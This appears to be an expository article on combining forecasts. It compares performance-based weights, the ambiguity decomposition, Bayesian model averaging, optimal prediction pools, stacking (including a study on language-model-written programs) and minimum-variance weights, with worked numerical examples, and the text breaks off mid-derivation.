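# Weighting Forecasts by Diversity as Well as Past Accuracy

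## Combining forecasts, and why differences between models matter

Forecast combination merges several forecasts of the same quantity into one. A central bank may run five models of next year's inflation, and a health agency may collect twenty teams' predictions of hospital admissions. Either can combine its forecasts instead of picking one. The combined forecast is a weighted average, calculated by multiplying each model's forecast by its weight and adding the products. The weights set how much each model counts. They sum to one and are normally non-negative. When the models issue probability distributions instead of single numbers, the same averaging applies to their densities, and statisticians call the result a linear pool.

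*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea of combining forecasts to Francis Galton, who noticed at a 1906 competition that the average of 787 guesses at an ox's weight was very close to the truth. The modern literature begins with *The Combination of Forecasts* (Bates and Granger, 1969). Bates and Granger combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using weights based on each set's past errors, and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone.

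A model's past accuracy and how its errors differ from those of other models both matter when setting weights, and the two can conflict. A model with a better record seems to deserve more weight, but a model with a middling record may miss in different directions from the rest, so that its errors cancel some of theirs. Weights based only on past accuracy don't account for this.

### Scoring a forecast

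The usual score for single-number forecasts is the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between forecast and outcome. Its square root, the RMSE, is in the same units as the quantity being forecast. Lower is better for both. Because the errors are squared, one miss of 4 adds as much to the MSE as sixteen misses of 1.

Distributions need a different kind of score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) survey the options in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, and two matter most for weighting models. The log score is the logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome, and higher is better. A model that put a density of 0.4 on the outcome scores −0.92, and one that put 0.004 there scores −5.52, so a single confident miss can sharply lower a good average score. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the distance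 between the forecast distribution and the outcome. It takes the squared gap between the forecast's cumulative distribution and a step that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome, and adds it up over all possible values. Lower is better, and for a single-number forecast the CRPS equals the absolute error. Both scores are proper, meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the distribution they believe.

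Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards to maximise, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) reports that most of the newer literature treats them as penalties to minimise. Whether a higher log score is better therefore depends on the paper's convention.

### Weights that follow the record, or ignore it

The simplest rule gives each of K models the same weight, 1/K. Equal weights need no data on past performance, and they are surprisingly hard to beat.

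Performance-only weights come from each model's own past accuracy. The standard version, which goes back to Bates and Granger, makes each weight proportional to the inverse of the model's MSE:

w_i = (1/MSE_i) / Σ_j (1/MSE_j)

A model with MSE 1 and a model with MSE 2 thus get weights of two thirds and one third. The forecaster still has to decide how much history to use, and can either compute the MSE over a rolling window of recent occasions or discount old errors gradually. Both methods adjust the weights as a model improves or deteriorates, but Wang and colleagues note that too short a window makes the weights noisy.

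Some forecasters raise the MSE to a power k before inverting it. With k = 0 the weights are equal, with k = 1 they are the inverse-MSE weights above, and as k grows the best model gets a larger share. If one model has an MSE of 1.0 and another has 1.1, then k = 1 splits the weight 52 to 48, while k = 50 gives the slightly better model 99%. With a large k, the scheme is winner-take-most, meaning that nearly all the weight goes to the model with the best record, even when its lead is small enough to be due to luck.

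None of these formulas accounts for how the models relate to one another. If two models have MSEs of 1.0 and 1.5, their inverse-MSE weights are 0.6 and 0.4. If someone submits the better model again under a new name, the weights become 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25, so the same forecast goes from 60% of the total to 75% without any new information. Diversity-aware weights also depend on how a model's forecasts or errors differ from those of the others. Minimum-variance weights, which use the correlations between errors, are the best-known example.

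### The ambiguity decomposition

For squared error, there is an exact explanation of why differences between models help. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994) derived it for groups of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, but the argument uses only algebra and applies to forecasts from any source.

Write y for the outcome on one occasion, f_i for model i's forecast, w_i for its weight and f_c for the combined forecast, so that f_c = Σ w_i f_i and the weights sum to one. Start by splitting each model's error at the combined forecast:

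f_i − y = (f_i − f_c) + (f_c − y)

Square both sides:

(f_i − y)² = (f_i − f_c)² + 2(f_i − f_c)(f_c − y) + (f_c − y)²

Then multiply by w_i and add over the models. The cross term becomes 2(f_c − y) times Σ w_i (f_i − f_c). That sum is zero, because Σ w_i f_i is f_c by definition and the weights sum to one. The final piece, (f_c − y)², is the same for every model and comes through unchanged. Rearranging gives

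(f_c − y)² = Σ w_i (f_i − y)² − Σ w_i (f_i − f_c)²

The squared error of the combined forecast equals the weighted average of the models' squared errors, minus the weighted spread of their forecasts around the combined forecast. Krogh and Vedelsby called this spread the ambiguity.

For setting weights it is handier to express the spread through pairs of models. Expanding the squares turns the spread into Σ w_i f_i² − f_c². If one instead adds up w_i w_j (f_i − f_j)² over every i and every j, the total expands to 2Σ w_i f_i² − 2f_c², which is exactly twice the spread, since each pair enters twice. Counting each pair once therefore gives the spread itself. Averaging over many occasions, with the weights held fixed, yields

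MSE_c = Σ w_i MSE_i − Σ_pairs w_i w_j D_ij

where D_ij is the mean squared disagreement between models i and j, the average of (f_i − f_j)². Kang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Forecast with Forecasts*, brought this pairwise version into the forecasting literature. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, write it in matrix form as w′S − ½w′Dw, with S the list of individual MSEs and D the table of pairwise disagreements. The practical gain is that a forecaster who has S and D can compute the combined MSE over that period for any fixed weights without going back to the data.

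The derivation requires squared error and weights that sum to one, but not unbiased models, bell-shaped errors or independence. If the weights are also non-negative, the disagreement term cannot be negative, so the combined forecast's squared error is never larger than the weighted average of its members' squared errors, although it can be larger than the best member's.

### Two near-copies and an outsider

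Suppose three models are unbiased, meaning their errors average out to zero. Models A and B are near-copies. Each has an MSE of 1.0, and their errors have a correlation of 0.95. Model C is less accurate, with an MSE of 1.5, but its errors have a correlation of only 0.2 with those of A and of B.

For unbiased models the mean squared disagreement follows from the MSEs and the correlation:

D_ij = MSE_i + MSE_j − 2 × correlation × √(MSE_i × MSE_j)

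That gives 0.10 for A and B, and 2.01 for C with either of them. We can then calculate the combined MSE for any weights.

| Weights on A, B, C | Weighted average MSE | Disagreement term | Combined MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model (1, 0, 0) | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| The two best (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1.000 | 0.025 | 0.975 |
| Inverse MSE (0.375, 0.375, 0.25) | 1.125 | 0.391 | 0.734 |
| Equal (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1.167 | 0.458 | 0.709 |
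| Half on C (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | 1.250 | 0.509 | 0.741 |

Averaging A with B barely reduces the error because the two forecasts are nearly identical. Adding C, the least accurate of the three, cuts the error by about a quarter. Equal weights beat inverse-MSE weights even though they give C more than its record warrants. With equal weights, the average MSE is (1 + 1 + 1.5)/3 = 1.167 and the disagreement term is (0.10 + 2.01 + 2.01)/9 = 0.458, so the combined MSE is 1.167 − 0.458 = 0.709. Switching from inverse-MSE to equal weights raises the average MSE by 0.042, but it also raises the disagreement term, which is subtracted, by 0.067. The inverse-MSE rule does worse because it weights A and B as if they were independent, which puts 75% of the weight on what is nearly a single forecast.

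The example's error correlation of 0.2 between C and the other two would be rare among professional GDP forecasters, though, so it makes adding C look more useful than it would usually be. Elliott (2011), in *Averaging and the Optimal Combination of Forecasts*, computed the error correlation for 1,229 pairs of forecasters, using real GDP forecasts from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters since 1980. Only one pair had a negative correlation, few were below 0.4, and the most common values were close to one. If C's correlation with A and B were 0.8 instead, equal weights would score 1.035 and inverse-MSE weights 1.010, both worse than using A alone.

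Winter and Nychka (2008), in *Model Averaging from a Geometrical Perspective*, a paper motivated by climate models, give a condition under which no weighted average with non-negative weights can beat the best single model. The condition is that, for every pair of models, the product of their errors, averaged over all occasions, exceeds the best model's MSE. For example, two unbiased models with MSEs of 1.0 and 4.0 and an error correlation of 0.6 meet the condition, because the average product of their errors is 1.2. This tends to happen when one model is much more accurate than the others and all of them err in the same direction.

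### Why more diversity is not always better

Because of the minus sign in the decomposition, more disagreement lowers the combined MSE if the weighted average MSE stays the same. Krogh and Vedelsby write "We want the networks to disagree!", but add that the individual errors must not rise in the process. Kang and colleagues compare only combinations with the same weighted average MSE. In practice that average is rarely constant. The weight w_i appears in both terms, so moving weight towards an unusual model changes the average accuracy as well as the disagreement. In the last row of the table, where C has half the weight, the disagreement term is the largest of all, but the combined MSE is worse than under equal weights.

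Krogh and Vedelsby show that, at the best non-negative weights, a model's own MSE minus its mean squared distance from the combined forecast is the same for every model with a positive weight. At equal weights this difference is 0.754 for A and B and 0.618 for C, so slightly more weight on C would still help. With half the weight on C, it is 0.479 for A and B and 1.004 for C, so C has far too much weight. Some models have a best weight of zero because their forecasts are too poor or too similar to the rest.

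Adding random noise to one model's forecasts makes the group more diverse but the combined forecast less accurate. Suppose independent random errors double the MSE of C's forecasts from 1.5 to 3.0. Under equal weights, the disagreement term, or ambiguity, rises from 0.458 to 0.791, but the average MSE rises more, from 1.167 to 1.667, so the combined MSE increases from 0.709 to 0.876. *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles* (Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo, 2005) explains why this holds generally. The average error and the ambiguity both contain a quantity made up of the models' own variances and the differences between their average forecasts. This quantity cancels when the ambiguity is subtracted from the average error, so increasing it does not reduce the combined error.

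The same identity is called the diversity prediction theorem in the "wisdom of crowds" literature, whose critics emphasize this point. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) stresses that the theorem guarantees only that the group's squared error never exceeds the average individual squared error. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) goes further and argues that the identity gives little insight into the effect of diversity unless individual ability is held fixed. That seems right, because the identity doesn't show how one of its terms changes when a forecaster deliberately changes another.

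Krogh and Vedelsby's own experiment fits this reading. They trained five small neural networks on 200 examples of a simple function and tried to make them differ by withholding a separate batch of examples from each. They hoped the extra disagreement would outweigh the loss from training on less data. With 40 examples withheld from each network, the combined error was about the same as with none withheld. They report that in other set-ups, withholding examples could either raise or lower the error.

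This form of the decomposition also holds only for squared loss and an arithmetic average. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023) point this out in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, and complain that people often cite the decomposition as the reason all ensembles work. The CRPS, which scores distributions, has a matching decomposition because it is built from squared gaps and a linear pool averages the cumulative distributions. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that the pool's expected score is the weighted average score minus a disagreement term. Under the log score, a linear pool still does at least as well as the weighted average of its members' scores, but the size of the gain depends on the densities at the value that occurs, so forecasters can't compute it beforehand.

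### Disagreement and error correlation

Disagreement is the distance between two models' forecasts, while error correlation is how much the models tend to miss in the same direction. Published work sometimes treats the two as the same. For example, Luo, Kang and Luo (2025), in *Bayesian Forecast Combination with Predictive Priors via Particle Filtering*, describe the diversity measure of Kang and colleagues as "pairwise error correlations", although its formula contains forecasts but no outcomes.

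The same disagreement between two models is compatible with very different error correlations, because the formula for D_ij above also contains the two MSEs. Disagreement and correlation are easy to confuse because the outcome cancels in the difference between two errors, so f_i − f_j equals model i's error minus model j's error. Model C disagrees with A by 2.01 on average. A hypothetical unbiased model with an MSE of 5.0 and an error correlation of 0.89 with A would disagree with A by just as much. Averaging A with C gives an MSE of 0.75, while averaging A with the hypothetical model gives 2.50. Someone who sees only the forecasts cannot tell these two models apart. Luo and colleagues similarly warn that rules based only on diversity can overvalue a model with persistently poor forecasts simply because it differs from better ones.

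Disagreement is an attractive measure because a forecaster can calculate it as soon as the forecasts arrive. Suppose A, B and C predict inflation of 2.0, 2.1 and 4.0 per cent. The equal-weights forecast is 2.7 per cent, and the disagreement term is 0.847 whatever happens next. If inflation turns out to be 2.0 per cent, C was far off and the combined forecast has a squared error of 0.49. If it turns out to be 4.0 per cent, A and B were far off and the squared error is 1.69.

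Disagreement between the models sets a minimum for their average squared error before the outcome is known. The combined forecast's squared error cannot be negative, so the models' average squared error must be at least 0.847 on this occasion, and at least one model will be wrong by a fair margin. Close agreement does not guarantee small errors, however, since Krogh and Vedelsby point out that models that agree closely can all be far off. Elliott observes that economic forecasts usually lie closer to each other than to the outcome, because all their errors include the shock that nobody foresaw.

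Unlike disagreement, error correlation measures shared mistakes, but estimating it requires a history of outcomes, and short histories give poor estimates. An estimated correlation of 0.2 from twenty quarters of data has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.27 to 0.59, assuming errors are normally distributed and independent from quarter to quarter. In the example, the equal-weights forecast would have an MSE of 0.45 at the low end of that range and 0.92 at the high end.

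## Bayesian weights from past performance alone

Bayesian model averaging (BMA) weights each model by the probability that it is the true one, given the data. In the standard formula, which Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, take as their starting point, model k gets the weight

w_k = P(M_k) p(y | M_k) / Σ_j P(M_j) p(y | M_j)

P(M_k) is the model's prior probability, which the forecaster sets before seeing the data and usually makes equal for all candidates. The other factor, p(y | M_k), is the marginal likelihood, which is the density the model assigns to the whole record of outcomes, averaged over the possible values of its unknown parameters.

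The marginal likelihood is also a forecasting record. It equals the density the model gave to the first outcome, times the density it gave to the second after seeing the first, and so on to the end. Its logarithm is therefore the sum of the model's one-step-ahead log scores, and with equal priors the formula reduces to

w_k ∝ exp(total log score of model k)

### Why the weights concentrate

The total in that exponent grows with every observation. Suppose one model's log score is higher than another's by 0.05 per observation on average, so it typically gives the outcome about 5% more density. After 50 observations its total lead is 2.5 and the odds in its favour are 12 to 1. The odds rise to 148 to 1 after 100 observations and about 22,000 to 1 after 200, even though the model has not become any better relative to its rival.

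If each model issues normal densities with a variance equal to its own MSE, the likelihood is proportional to MSE^(−n/2), so BMA is roughly the powered inverse-MSE rule from the previous section with k = n/2. A hundred observations correspond to k = 50, the setting that gave 99% of the weight to a slightly better model. BMA by construction gives most of the weight to one model, and a longer record increases that model's share.

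This is the right behaviour when one of the candidates generated the data. The odds then express how likely a model is to be the true one, and 200 observations can reasonably be enough to identify it. Yao and colleagues note that BMA is optimal in this case if the priors are correct. Statisticians call this case M-closed. When the truth lies outside the list, they call the case M-complete if the truth could be specified in principle and M-open if it could not.

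When no candidate model is true, the weights still converge on the one with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth, meaning the smallest expected shortfall in log score compared with the true distribution. A weight of 99.99% then means only that the model is the least wrong of the set by this measure, and the other models may still have something to add.

Geweke and Amisano's *Prediction with Misspecified Models* compares three models of seven US macroeconomic series over 179 quarters from 1966 to 2010: a model derived from economic theory (DSGE), a vector autoregression (VAR) that relates each series to recent values of all seven, and a dynamic factor model (DFM) that condenses many series into a few common factors. From the early 1970s onwards, BMA put essentially all the weight on the DFM. Yet between 1985 and 2007 the DFM had the worst record, with an average log score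 of −4.81 a quarter against −4.48 for the VAR. BMA still kept nearly all the weight on the DFM because it had built up a lead over the VAR of about 68 points in total log score by the end of 1984, and lost only about 31 of them over the next 92 quarters.

Another weakness of BMA is that the marginal likelihood depends on the prior for each model's parameters, even when that prior barely affects the forecasts. Yao and colleagues give the example of a parameter whose estimate is likely to fall between −1 and 1. Normal priors with standard deviations of 10 and 1,000 are both practically flat over that range, but switching from the narrower prior to the wider one divides the model's posterior probability by about 100.

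### What a near-copy does to the weights

Since the priors have to sum to one, the number of times a model appears on the list affects its weight. Yao and colleagues illustrate this with data from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1. The eight candidate models are normal distributions with the same standard deviation and integer means from 1 to 8, so none of them matches the true distribution.

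Suppose 15 observations average exactly 3.4. With priors of 1/8 each, BMA gives 82% of the weight to the model with mean 3 and 18% to the model with mean 4. If someone lists the mean-4 model a second time, each of the nine entries has a prior of 1/9, and the two copies together get 31%. Five copies get 53%, more than the mean-3 model, which fits better, although the data are the same. In Yao and colleagues' simulations with 15 observations, BMA's forecasts got worse as they added copies.

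Duplication matters most when the record is short. After 100 observations with the same average, the odds favor the mean-3 model by 22,000 to 1, so doubling its rival's prior makes no practical difference. A forecaster who knows about the copies can also split one model's prior among them. Yao and colleagues mention "dilution priors", which do this for linear models by giving less prior probability to models that are close to one another, though someone still has to decide what counts as close.

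### Shorter memories and softer scores

Several modifications keep BMA's basic recipe, in which each model's weight depends on its own record, but slow the concentration.

A rolling window counts only the last N log scores. With N = 50 and an average lead of 0.05 per observation, the expected log odds stay at 2.5, or 12 to 1, however long the full record becomes. Luck can still move the odds a long way. If the difference between the two models' scores has a standard deviation of 0.5 per observation, the total lead over 50 independent observations has a standard deviation of about 3.5. A total lead one standard deviation above its expected value gives odds of 400 to 1, while one standard deviation below gives 2.7 to 1 in favour of the worse model.

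A forgetting factor discounts old scores gradually. Raftery, Kárný and Ettler, in *Online Prediction Under Model Uncertainty via Dynamic Model Averaging*, developed this approach to predict the output of a steel rolling mill, and allowed the "correct" model to change over time. Bernaciak and Griffin (2022), in *A loss discounting framework for model averaging and selection in time series models*, set out the two steps that follow each outcome:

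1. Multiply each model's weight by the density it gave to the outcome, and rescale so that the weights sum to one. This is ordinary Bayesian updating.
2. Raise each weight to a power α between 0 and 1, and rescale again. This pulls the weights towards equality before the next forecast.

When α = 1, the second step has no effect and the result is standard BMA. When α is close to 0, the weights are nearly equal. A score's influence is multiplied by α each period, so a score from eleven periods before the latest one counts for 31% as much as the latest with α = 0.9 and 2% as much with α = 0.7. A steady lead of d per observation now produces log odds of at most dα/(1 − α). For a lead of 0.05, the maximum odds are about 141 to 1 with α = 0.99 and 1.6 to 1 with α = 0.9.

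The choice of α therefore largely determines whether the scheme spreads the weight or concentrates it, and Bernaciak and Griffin find that estimating it from the data is key to good performance. Their framework forms one combined forecast for each of several values of α, then weights these combinations by their discounted scores. It beat competing methods on exchange rates, with between 32 and 2,048 forecasts per period, but they use US inflation, with only four models, to illustrate its limitations. *Sequential Bayesian Predictive Synthesis* (2023) adds that the forecaster still has to choose carefully the discount factor used to weight the combinations. Forgetting also does not prevent concentration when one model is far ahead. Raftery reported that with a few physically based models of the rolling mill, one of them clearly best, the weights quickly converged on that one.

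Tempering multiplies every log score by a constant below one, which is the same as raising the likelihood to that power. With a constant of 0.1, the odds of 22,000 to 1 after 200 observations become 2.7 to 1. But the log odds still grow with the number of observations, and after 2,000 the odds are again 22,000 to 1.

Yao and colleagues propose Pseudo-BMA+, a softened version that accounts for luck directly. It replaces the marginal likelihood with scores on held-out data, which makes it much less sensitive to the parameter priors. It then reweights the observations at random many times, calculates the model weights each time, and averages them. If a model's lead comes from a handful of observations, the lead will disappear in many of the reweightings, and the other models will keep some weight.

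All these versions still weight models by performance alone. Two models with the same scores get the same weight whether they miss on the same occasions or on different ones, and a near-copy of another model still gets a full share. *The Evolution of Forecast Density Combinations in Economics* (Aastveit, Mitchell and colleagues, 2018) also points out that weights built from each model's log score do not necessarily maximise the log score of the combined forecast.

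### Optimal prediction pools

The alternative is to maximise that score directly. Geweke and Amisano (2009), in *Optimal Prediction Pools*, define the optimal pool as the linear pool whose weights solve

maximise Σ_t log( Σ_i w_i p_i(y_t) ), subject to w_i ≥ 0 and Σ_i w_i = 1

where p_i(y_t) is the density that model i gave to the outcome at time t before it was known. Hall and Mitchell had proposed the same criterion in 2007. The objective is concave in the weights, so it has no false peaks and a computer finds the solution almost at once.

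BMA adds up each model's log scores and then compares the models. The method here averages the models' densities on each occasion before taking the logarithm. Geweke and Amisano show how much this difference matters with a small example of three models and two outcomes.

| Forecast | Density given to outcome 1 | Density given to outcome 2 | Total log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −1.83 |
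| Model 2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | −2.30 |
| Model 3 | 1.0 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| Models 2 and 3, half each | 0.55 | 0.55 | −1.20 |

The optimal pool gives weight to models 2 and 3 but none to model 1, which has the best record. Models 2 and 3 each fail badly once, on different occasions, and their average beats model 1 both times. If the same pattern repeated 50 times, Bayesian model averaging would put practically all the weight on model 1.

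The result follows from a condition on the ratio of each model's density to the pool's density at the observed outcome, averaged over time. At the best weights, this average is exactly 1 for every model with a positive weight and at most 1 for every model with zero weight. Model 1's ratio is 0.4/0.55 = 0.73 on both occasions, so it gets no weight. The ratio can be large only when the pool gave the outcome little density, so a model gets weight for doing well where the others do badly. A model that nearly copies the pool's forecast has a ratio close to 1 everywhere and adds almost nothing. The objective favors complementary models, even without a diversity term, because it scores the combined forecast.

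In *Prediction with Misspecified Models*, Geweke and Amisano give a less artificial example with two fixed densities. The first predicts well most of the time but gives a probability below 0.001 to outcomes of 3 or more, which occur about 5% of the time. The second looks much worse because it puts a quarter of its probability on events that almost never happen. Over 100 observations, their expected log scores are −269.1 and −307.5, and BMA gives the second model a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. The optimal pool gives it a weight of 0.092, because the second model covers the outcomes the first nearly rules out. This raises the expected score to −230.3, compared with −225.3 for the true distribution.

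If one of the candidate models were true, its weight in an optimal pool would approach one as the record grew, as it would in BMA. Substantial weights on several models after a long record are therefore evidence that none of them is true.

### The evidence on stock returns and the US economy

The main experiment in *Optimal Prediction Pools* uses daily returns on the S&P 500. Geweke and Amisano fitted six models to rolling samples of 1,250 trading days and scored their next-day forecasts on 7,324 days between December 1976 and December 2005. The simplest model treats returns as independent draws from a normal distribution. In GARCH and EGARCH, volatility depends on recent returns, and t-GARCH adds heavier tails. In the stochastic volatility model, volatility follows its own random process, and the Markov mixture switches between hidden states.

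| Model | Total log score | Weight in the optimal pool | Points the pool loses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-GARCH | −9,317.50 | 0.417 | 15.51 |
| Markov mixture | −9,336.60 | 0.264 | 31.25 |
| Stochastic volatility | −9,460.93 | 0 | 0 |
| EGARCH | −9,549.41 | 0.319 | 19.47 |
| GARCH | −9,574.41 | 0 | 0 |
| Normal | −10,570.80 | 0 | 0 |

t-GARCH led the Markov mixture by 19 points, which would give it BMA odds of about 200 million to 1. The optimal pool scored −9,264.83, about 53 points better than t-GARCH. It gave almost a third of the weight to EGARCH, which trailed t-GARCH by 232 points, and none to the stochastic volatility model, which had a better record than EGARCH. A pool of just EGARCH and the Markov mixture beat t-GARCH by 37 points.

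A model with a large weight does not necessarily contribute much to the pool. Removing the Markov mixture hurts the pool most, although it has the smallest positive weight, and removing t-GARCH hurts it least, although it has the largest. The other models can partly replace one that is removed, and a model's weight does not show how well they can do so.

The weights above use the whole sample, which no forecaster had at the time. When Geweke and Amisano recalculated the weights each day from past data alone, the pool scored −9,267.82, only 3 points lower. Equal weights on the three useful models scored −9,265.62, so optimising the weights gained almost nothing over a plain average, although a forecaster would have had to know which three models to average. The pool's 53-point gain over t-GARCH is also modest when spread over 7,324 days, because the pool typically gave each day's outcome only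 about 0.7% more density.

The gain was much larger for the US economy. Over the full 179 quarters, the DFM, the best single model, averaged −6.107, the optimal pool −5.801 and equal weights −5.803. Geweke and Amisano chose the optimal weights with hindsight, but equal weights achieved nearly the same gain without it. But between 1985 and 2007, equal weights averaged −4.493, slightly worse than the VAR alone at −4.477.

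Pools seem to gain most when their members draw on different information. Garland Durham's study of the S&P 500 pooled models based on daily returns, intraday returns and option prices. The optimal pools put substantial weight on all three sources, and their prediction probabilities exceeded those of conventional models by up to 5.29%.

### Stacking

Stacking solves the same kind of problem for data that need not come in time order. It began as a method for single-number predictions, and Yao and colleagues extended it to whole distributions. Their weights solve

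maximise (1/n) Σ_i log( Σ_k w_k p(y_i | y_−i, M_k) ), subject to w_k ≥ 0 and Σ_k w_k = 1

where y_−i stands for all the data except observation i. Each model predicts every observation after learning from the others. Without this precaution, a flexible model could get a high weight simply for fitting the data it had already seen. Refitting each model n times is slow, so Yao and colleagues approximate the held-out densities from a single fit, and refit only for observations where a diagnostic shows that the approximation is poor. For a time series, the natural held-out forecast is the one made before the outcome, and stacking with the log score then becomes the optimal prediction pool.

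Stacking can also use scores other than the log score. With squared error, it minimises the MSE of the combined forecast, so the trade-off between accuracy and disagreement follows from the ambiguity decomposition and nobody has to choose it. For the near-copies A and B and the outsider C of the previous section, the best weights are about 0.316, 0.316 and 0.368. C gets the most weight even though it is the least accurate model, and the combined MSE is 0.707, compared with 0.709 under equal weights.

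Le and Clarke (2016) prove in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings* that when a true model exists but is not on the list, stacking weights minimise the expected loss as the sample grows. They also show that the stacking error depends only on the range of forecasts the models can produce in combination, so adding an exact copy of a model does not change it. One of their examples suggests that requiring weights to sum to one can be too restrictive. If an outcome is the sum of two unrelated effects and each model captures one of them, the constraint gives each model a weight of one half, and the combined forecast is half the size it should be.

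Yao and colleagues compared stacking with BMA in several settings. With the eight normal distributions, they drew samples of 3 to 200 observations and averaged the results over 500 simulations. Stacking had the higher log score except in extremely small samples. BMA converged on the mean-3 model, while stacking kept a mixture. Adding copies of the mean-4 model did not change stacking's forecasts.

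In a regression experiment, 15 variables each had a weak effect on the outcome. When each candidate model used only one variable, none of the models was true, and stacking did best. In a second setup, the first model used one variable, the second used two, and so on up to all 15. The largest model was then true, which should have suited BMA. With large samples, almost every method put its full weight on the true model, but BMA did not, because the priors on the parameters distorted its marginal likelihoods.

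Yao and colleagues' example of wells in Bangladesh shows how a simple model can help a better one. They used eight models to predict which of 3,020 households with arsenic in their wells would switch to a safe well. Stacking gave most of the weight to a flexible model with curved effects of distance and arsenic. It also gave 0.09 to a plain logistic regression, even though the flexible model contains it as a special case. For very short distances, the flexible model's predicted probability of switching falls as the distance to the safe well grows. Yao and colleagues treat this as a flaw, because such curves tend to fluctuate at the edges of the data. Mixing in the simple model makes the fall a little flatter.

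### Short samples

Stacking estimates its weights from the same limited record that BMA uses, and the best weights for a short record can be far from the best weights for the future. In the example with two outcomes, the optimal pool excludes model 1 because of two observations. Yao and colleagues report that stacking was unstable for extremely small samples in the regression experiment with a true model, and that their approximation to the held-out scores was poor with fewer than about five observations per parameter. The weights in Geweke and Amisano's pools were also unstable, swinging widely in the first part of the stock-return record and for roughly the first dozen quarters of the macroeconomic one.

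A pool can forecast well even when its weights are unstable. Its score is quite flat near the peak, so weights some way from the best ones can score almost as well. In the pool of GARCH and EGARCH, the weight on EGARCH was 0.63 with the full sample but averaged 0.39 when Geweke and Amisano updated it daily, and the difference lowered the score by about 2 points over 29 years. The flatness also means that the data provide little information about the exact weights, and that optimising them can improve only a little on equal weights among useful models.

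In *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators*, Zulj, Jin and Magnusson (2024) simulated samples of 50 and 100 observations, repeating each setting 10,000 times. The outcomes depended on 1,000 variables, of which the candidate models used only 14. Stacking predicted as well as or better than choosing the model with the best cross-validation score, and its advantage was largest in the smaller and noisier samples. But choosing one model is an easy benchmark to beat in those conditions, because the choice is noisy. The candidates also differed only in their priors, which limits how much bad weights can worsen the forecast. The simulations do not show that stacking would beat equal weights with 50 observations and models of very different quality.

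### Models written by a language model

*Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (Bhide, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares BMA and stacking on models written by a language model. In Large Language Bayes, which Domke introduced in 2025, a language model turns a problem description into many small statistical programs, and BMA combines their results. There is no reason to expect any of the programs to be true.

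Bhide and colleagues predicted US counties' expected annual losses from three hazards (hurricanes, inland flooding and wildfire), with 20 counties for training and 10 for testing. For each hazard, they generated 250 programs with the model Qwen2.5 Coder 32B and kept those that ran properly. Their version of stacking penalizes moving away from the BMA weights, and they set the penalty's strength using separate validation data.

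| Task | Largest BMA weight | Largest stacking weights | Test log score, BMA | Test log score, stacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | 1.000 | 0.759, 0.238 | −5.983 | −5.999 |
| Inland flooding | 1.000 | 0.588, 0.412 | −370.340 | −370.340 |
| Wildfire | 0.998 | 0.666, 0.334 | −177.922 | −177.897 |

BMA put practically all the weight on one program in every task, even with only 20 observations. Stacking spread the weight over two programs, and in the hurricane task it gave almost none to the program that BMA had chosen. The two methods' test scores hardly differ. Bhide and colleagues conclude that stacking represents the uncertainty about models better without reducing accuracy, but they acknowledge that they have not shown that the weights reflect the true uncertainty. With ten test counties per task, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in accuracy in either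 direction.

The flooding result suggests another explanation for the tie. BMA relied on one program and stacking moved 41% of the weight to a second, yet the two methods' test scores match to three decimal places, most likely because the two programs make almost the same predictions. Bhide and colleagues removed programs with identical code, but programs with different code can still describe the same model. In that case, stacking divided the weight between near-copies, which added almost no diversity to the forecast.

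## Weights from the correlations between forecast errors

With squared error, Bates and Granger's 1969 formula gives the best joint weights directly, without a search. These minimum-variance weights depend only on the size of each model's errors and the correlation between the models' errors.

### Two models

Suppose two unbiased models have error standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. If model 1 gets weight w and model 2 gets 1 − w, the combined forecast has

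MSE_c = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w)ρσ₁σ₂

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero and solving gives

w = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

When ρ = 0, this is the inverse-MSE rule. Models A and C in the earlier example have MSEs of 1.0 and 1.5 and an error correlation of 0.2, so A's weight is 1.255/2.010 = 0.624 and the combined MSE is 0.716.

The ambiguity decomposition leads to the same weight. For two models it reads

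MSE_c = w MSE₁ + (1 − w) MSE₂ − w(1 − w)D₁₂

where D₁₂ is the mean squared disagreement. Setting the derivative to zero again gives

w = 1/2 + (MSE₂ − MSE₁) / (2D₁₂)

For unbiased models, D₁₂ equals the denominator of the first formula, and substituting it turns one formula into the other. In the second, which is easier to interpret, the forecaster starts with equal weights and shifts weight towards the more accurate model. The shift is smaller when the two models disagree more. For A and C, it is 0.5/(2 × 2.010) = 0.124.

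Under squared error, the disagreement term has a coefficient of exactly one, which fixes how much diversity counts. If a forecaster doubled that coefficient, A's weight would fall to 0.562 and the MSE would rise from 0.716 to 0.724. With two models, doubling the coefficient moves the weights halfway to equality. This raises the MSE when the forecaster knows the true MSEs and correlation, but it can help when the forecaster has only rough estimates of them.

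### Any number of models

Bates and Granger treated only pairs, and as Wang and colleagues recount, later work extended the method to longer lists. Let V be the covariance matrix of the errors. Its diagonal holds the models' MSEs (assuming no bias), and its other entries hold the covariances, each of which is a correlation times two standard deviations. The combined MSE is then w′Vw. Write ι for a column of ones. Minimising w′Vw subject to weights that sum to one gives the condition

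Vw = λι

where λ is the same number for every model. Solving for the weights gives

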